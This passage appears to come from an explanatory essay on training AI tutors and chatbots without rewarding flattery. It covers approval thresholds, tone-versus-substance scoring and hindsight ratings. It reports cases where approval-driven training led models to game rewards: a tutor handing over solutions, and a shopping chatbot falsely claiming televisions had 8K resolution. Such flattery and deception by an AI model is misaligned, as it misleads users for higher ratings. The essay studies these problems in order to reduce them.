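Maximising learning subject to a minimum approval of 5 instead rules out the demanding policy and selects the guiding one. Unlike a weighted sum, this rule never lets more learning make up for approval below 5. Approval above the minimum adds no reward, so training does less to encourage flattery.

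For training, a developer can turn the minimum into a penalty:

reward = learning − λ × max(0, 5 − approval)

The penalty applies only when approval is below 5. The guiding policy scores 5 and the demanding one scores 10 − 2λ, so the guiding policy scores higher if λ is more than 2.5.

Someone still has to choose the minimum rating. Raising it to 7 would leave only the reassuring policy, and lowering it to 3 would lead the developer to select the demanding one. An average can also hide students whom the tutor treats badly, since half the students giving 9 and half giving 3 would still average 6. To prevent this, a developer could limit the share of students who give very low ratings. Ratings also depend on what students expect, so a demanding tutor might meet the minimum if it explained its methods, as the Harvard physics instructor did.

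Macina and colleagues' results show why it can be important to state a requirement separately. In their system, a dialogue earned a fixed penalty if the tutor said something false or handed over the solution, however much the student improved. When they trained a small tutor without this penalty, the share of dialogues that handed over the solution rose from 31% to 61%. The student's average gain hardly changed, at 0.23 compared with 0.25, so the learning reward did almost nothing to discourage this. This was one training run with a simulated student, but rudeness could persist in the same way if it does not affect test scores.

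### Scoring tone and substance separately

A developer can also use approval to measure what people can judge well. Students know whether a comment felt respectful and addressed their question. They are worse at judging whether it was accurate or taught them anything, so the developer should measure accuracy by checking the comment against a solution, and learning by testing students later. Amanda Askell, a lead author of Claude's constitution, makes a similar distinction in Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026). She considers it acceptable for Claude to tell people things that are hard to hear, but not to be harsh or mean.

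*Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) introduces a test of whether tutors remain "kind-but-correct" when students press them to agree. It uses short dialogues in which the student's misconception stays the same, while the kind of pressure and how confident the student sounds vary. Tutors are scored on their reply after the pressure, which is useful because a tutor may correct a mistake politely at first and then give in.

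People mix tone and substance in their ratings. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often called flattering models objective, and a student who dislikes a correction may call it rude. One way to address this is to write the same correction in several ways and ask a judge to confirm that each version contains the same diagnosis and next step. Developers would then use students' ratings only to choose among those versions. Students could still favor a warmer comment, but not one that left out the mistake. This works only if the judge notices when softer wording has made a correction too vague to use.

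### Ratings after the consequences are known

Another option is to keep approval but ask for it later. OpenAI said that, in its overly flattering GPT-4o update, it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) explains that people who rate advice straight away have to guess how it will turn out, and the advice influences their guess. A model can therefore get better ratings by making people too optimistic.

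In Liang and colleagues' method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), a language model simulates what a person does after getting a chatbot's advice and what happens next. The evaluator rates the advice only after seeing this outcome. The simulation must determine the outcome independently of the chatbot's claims. If the chatbot says a television has a feature it lacks, the simulated customer must still discover that the feature is missing. The simulation may contain errors, but the chatbot cannot gain by influencing them.

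The main test used a shopping chatbot. Each customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and three products to choose from. The chatbot knew the products' features, but customers had to ask about them. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers, simulated the outcomes and chose the better of two conversations. These choices produced 10,000 comparisons for training. One chatbot learned from comparisons made immediately, and another from comparisons made after the customer found out whether the purchase met the requirement.

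Liang and colleagues also scored the true value of each decision. Buying nothing scored 0 and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. A suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying $1,000 for a television when the cheapest suitable one was $800 scored 0.8. In simulation, training on immediate choices raised satisfaction but lowered true value below zero. In one example, the chatbot trained this way falsely claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution, while the one trained with hindsight said none did.

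The researchers then randomly assigned 200 people to shop with one of the two chatbots.

| | Trained on immediate choices | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Regret here means that buyers chose to return the product once they knew whether it met their requirement. Hindsight training barely lowered the immediate ratings, so a developer who looked only at those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the chatbot that served people much better.

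Learning is harder to simulate than shopping. A simulation can look up whether a television has 8K resolution in a table of features, but predicting what a student will be able to do after reading a comment would require a realistic simulated student, which developers do not yet have.

After a delayed test, developers could instead show real students their original work, the comment on it and their test result, and ask how useful the comment was. But unlike a buyer who can see that a television is unsuitable, a student cannot see what score different feedback would have produced. A student with a poor mark may blame a good comment. The study of painting styles found that people can misjudge what taught them most even after taking a test. Developers would therefore need to check students' hindsight ratings against randomised comparisons of test scores.

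Delayed ratings should be more reliable when people can see the consequences for themselves, such as whether a letter won a refund or a bug came back. They can also record whether students are glad, looking back, that the tutor made them do the work. That judgment, which a test score cannot measure, is close to what Askell and colleagues mean by help that a person would endorse on reflection.
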